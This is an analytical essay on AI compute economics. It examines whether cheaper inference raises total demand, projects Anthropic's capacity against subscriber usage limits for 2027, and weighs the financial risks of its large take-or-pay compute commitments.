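In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because cheaper power made engines worth using in more places. The same could happen with AI. Suppose people run 100 tasks a day and each takes 10 units of computing, for a total of 1,000 units. A new model does each task with 5 units. If people now run 150 tasks a day, the total falls to 750 units, but if they run 300, it rises to 1,500.

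*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, found some evidence of this. When some small, fast models became very cheap, people used them for many more tasks and total token use rose. Across all models, however, price had little effect on use, and many customers kept paying for expensive models such as Claude Sonnet.

Spending data also show that use has outgrown the savings. You and Bye (2026) report in *An update on AI's most important number* that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between the start of 2026 and August. The monthly doubling Emberson found among OpenAI's researchers is also measured in dollars, not tokens. But models improved greatly over the same period, so people may have used them more because they could do more, not because they were cheaper.

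Subscribers don't pay per token, so cheaper inference affects them by changing how much work their allowance covers. If a new model needs half as much computing per task and Anthropic counts the model's tokens at half the rate, someone who always reaches the weekly limit can do twice as much work. That person still uses as much computing as before, so Anthropic saves nothing.

### Two scenarios for 2027

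In a simple projection with two scenarios, whether the limits ease depends heavily on a few numbers. Both scenarios use Parekh's figures for Anthropic's total capacity, 5 GW in 2026 and 9.5 GW in 2027, and assume that it all arrives on time.

| Growth from the end of 2026 to the end of 2027 | Limits ease | Limits tighten |
|---|---|---|
| Megawatts | 1.9× | 1.9× |
| Inference per megawatt | 2.4× | 1.3× |
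| Subscribers' share of the chips | unchanged | unchanged |
| **Supply for subscribers** | **4.6×** | **2.5×** |
| Number of subscribers | 1.5× | 2× |
| Computing each would use without a limit | 2× | 3× |
| **Demand from subscribers** | **3×** | **6×** |
| Supply growth divided by demand growth | 1.5 | 0.4 |

The lower figure for inference per megawatt is based on OpenAI's growth in 2025. Its power capacity tripled that year while its computing power grew about fourfold, according to Epoch AI, so each megawatt supplied about a third more computing power. The higher figure also assumes that chips keep getting better at running agents as quickly as Li found.

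The demand figures are guesses. The threefold increase per person is similar to the rise in spending per developer by Anthropic's business customers between mid-2025 and 2026. The estimate that subscribers will double in a year may be too low, since subscription revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was already more than twice the average of the previous two quarters. The second scenario therefore looks somewhat more likely, unless subscriber growth slows.

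In the second scenario, Anthropic would have about 24% more computing per subscriber but might still have to cut the limit, because light users would use more of their allowance. The nine light subscribers and one heavy one from the earlier example use about $5,200 worth of tokens a month under the current limit. With 24% more capacity, Anthropic could provide $6,400 worth, but if the light users tripled their use, they alone would want $8,100 worth.

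Anthropic could avoid such a cut by giving subscribers a larger share of its computing. They get about an eighth, by the rough estimate used earlier, and meeting all their demand in the second scenario would require about a third. That would take a great deal of computing from research. Anthropic could instead steer subscribers toward smaller models, which is how Epoch AI expects everyday users to cope with a shortage.

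The new capacity will also arrive unevenly. Limits might rise when a large site opens and fall again a few months later as use catches up, much as they did between May and September 2026.

### What if the customers leave?

The opposite danger is that the chips arrive and too few people pay to use them. Under a take-or-pay contract, Anthropic owes the money anyway. Suppose a company expects $20 billion in revenue a year, has committed to $10 billion of computing, and has $7 billion of other costs. Its ratio of revenue to computing spending is close to Anthropic's in the second quarter of 2026, when Anthropic took in a little over two dollars for each dollar it spent on computing.

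| | Demand as planned | Demand 25% below plan |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $20 billion | $15 billion |
| Computing under take-or-pay | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Other costs | $7 billion | $7 billion |
| **Result** | **$3 billion profit** | **$2 billion loss** |
| Result if it paid only for computing it used | $3 billion profit | $0.5 billion profit |

Under a take-or-pay contract, the company pays for capacity whether or not it uses it, and it starts losing money when demand is 15% below plan. It could withstand a 30% shortfall if it paid only for what it used.

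Anthropic's real commitments are growing quickly. It expects $70.7 billion of its obligations to fall due in the year to September 2027. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate. If sales had stopped growing in September, those obligations would have exceeded the year's revenue. But Anthropic could avoid some of them. Cape Fear Advisors put the longer-term, committed part at about $45.8 billion, and Anthropic can leave its SpaceX deal in the spring of 2027.

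Anthropic's customers have made much weaker promises. According to Kahn, many can use less or cancel with little or no notice. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported that in June 2026 some companies were already reconsidering their AI spending and looking at cheaper models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* found that when a better model comes out, customers tend to leave older models while the prices of those models stay the same. One disappointing Claude release could therefore leave Anthropic with a lot of unused chips.

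Subscribers would benefit from such a glut. Anthropic would already have paid for the chips, so raising the limits would cost it little. It could also use the spare chips for research, but that wouldn't bring in revenue that year.

The whole industry could end up with too many chips at once. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's best models. Together, these agents could work more hours than all American knowledge workers do now. If companies couldn't find that much work for them, token prices would probably fall just as Anthropic's bills peaked.

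### How Anthropic tries to reduce the risk

Anthropic gives large customers a discount for signing multi-year, minimum-spend contracts that they can't cancel. Revenue under contract but not yet earned rose 28%, from $10.8 billion in June 2026 to $13.8 billion in September, while quarterly revenue grew 47%. That $13.8 billion would cover only about 1.5% of Anthropic's total spending commitments.

Anthropic's flexible contracts help more. If demand fell, Anthropic could first drop SpaceX, its most expensive source of computing, and save about $3.1 billion a month. It could also avoid paying parts of the $213.8 billion in conditional or terminable commitments.

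Suppliers also take on some of the lenders' risk. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the chips sold, and must then cover most of the remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt. The largest part of the protected debt pays 5.75% interest, and the unprotected debt pays 8.5%.

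This makes the chips cheaper to finance, but Anthropic still owes the rent. The protection could cost Broadcom a lot if demand for AI fell everywhere, because used chips would then sell for very little.

### Has Anthropic bought too much or too little?

According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), a company hurts its profits if it buys too much capacity and can't serve its customers if it buys too little. Critics think Anthropic has bought too much. The day after Bloomberg reported the Lambda deal, Ehsan (2026) argued in *Anthropic Just Committed $35 Billion to Compute* that Anthropic was promising money it had not yet raised. Anthropic would still owe the full amount if investors lost interest in AI or a new model disappointed. Ehsan quotes the strategist Neil Campling, who said that Anthropic would probably need to sell shares to the public to pay for such deals.

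The criticism was too strong for the Lambda deal alone. At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about four times the deal's six-year cost. It has since listed its shares as well. The concern is more serious for the full $900.9 billion, which is about six times those funds and 13 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue.

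Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic has bought too little capacity. In late October, he wrote of its roughly $800 billion in commitments, "They will need more." By his count, Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, and its operations had generated a net $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of the year. Lenders have also been willing to finance its expansion. Epoch AI found nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building program that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. But Broadcom and Google backed most of that debt. Nscale, which had no comparable backer for its Anthropic deal, was still looking for money in November.

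The disagreement is mostly about how fast Anthropic's revenue will grow. About $451.6 billion of its commitments fall due by the end of 2030, an average of $106 billion a year. For Anthropic to pay that and keep computing costs at 50% to 58% of revenue, as in the second and third quarters of 2026, its annualized sales would have to grow by roughly 40% to 50% a year, from $80 billion in October to about $350 billion to $450 billion by the end of 2030.

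That would be a sharp slowdown for Anthropic, whose annualized revenue grew ninefold in 2025, but very few companies have ever sold that much. If it grows faster, it will need more chips than it has ordered and will probably keep rationing Claude Code. If it grows only 20% a year, computing would take nearly 90% of its revenue, leaving too little for salaries and other expenses.
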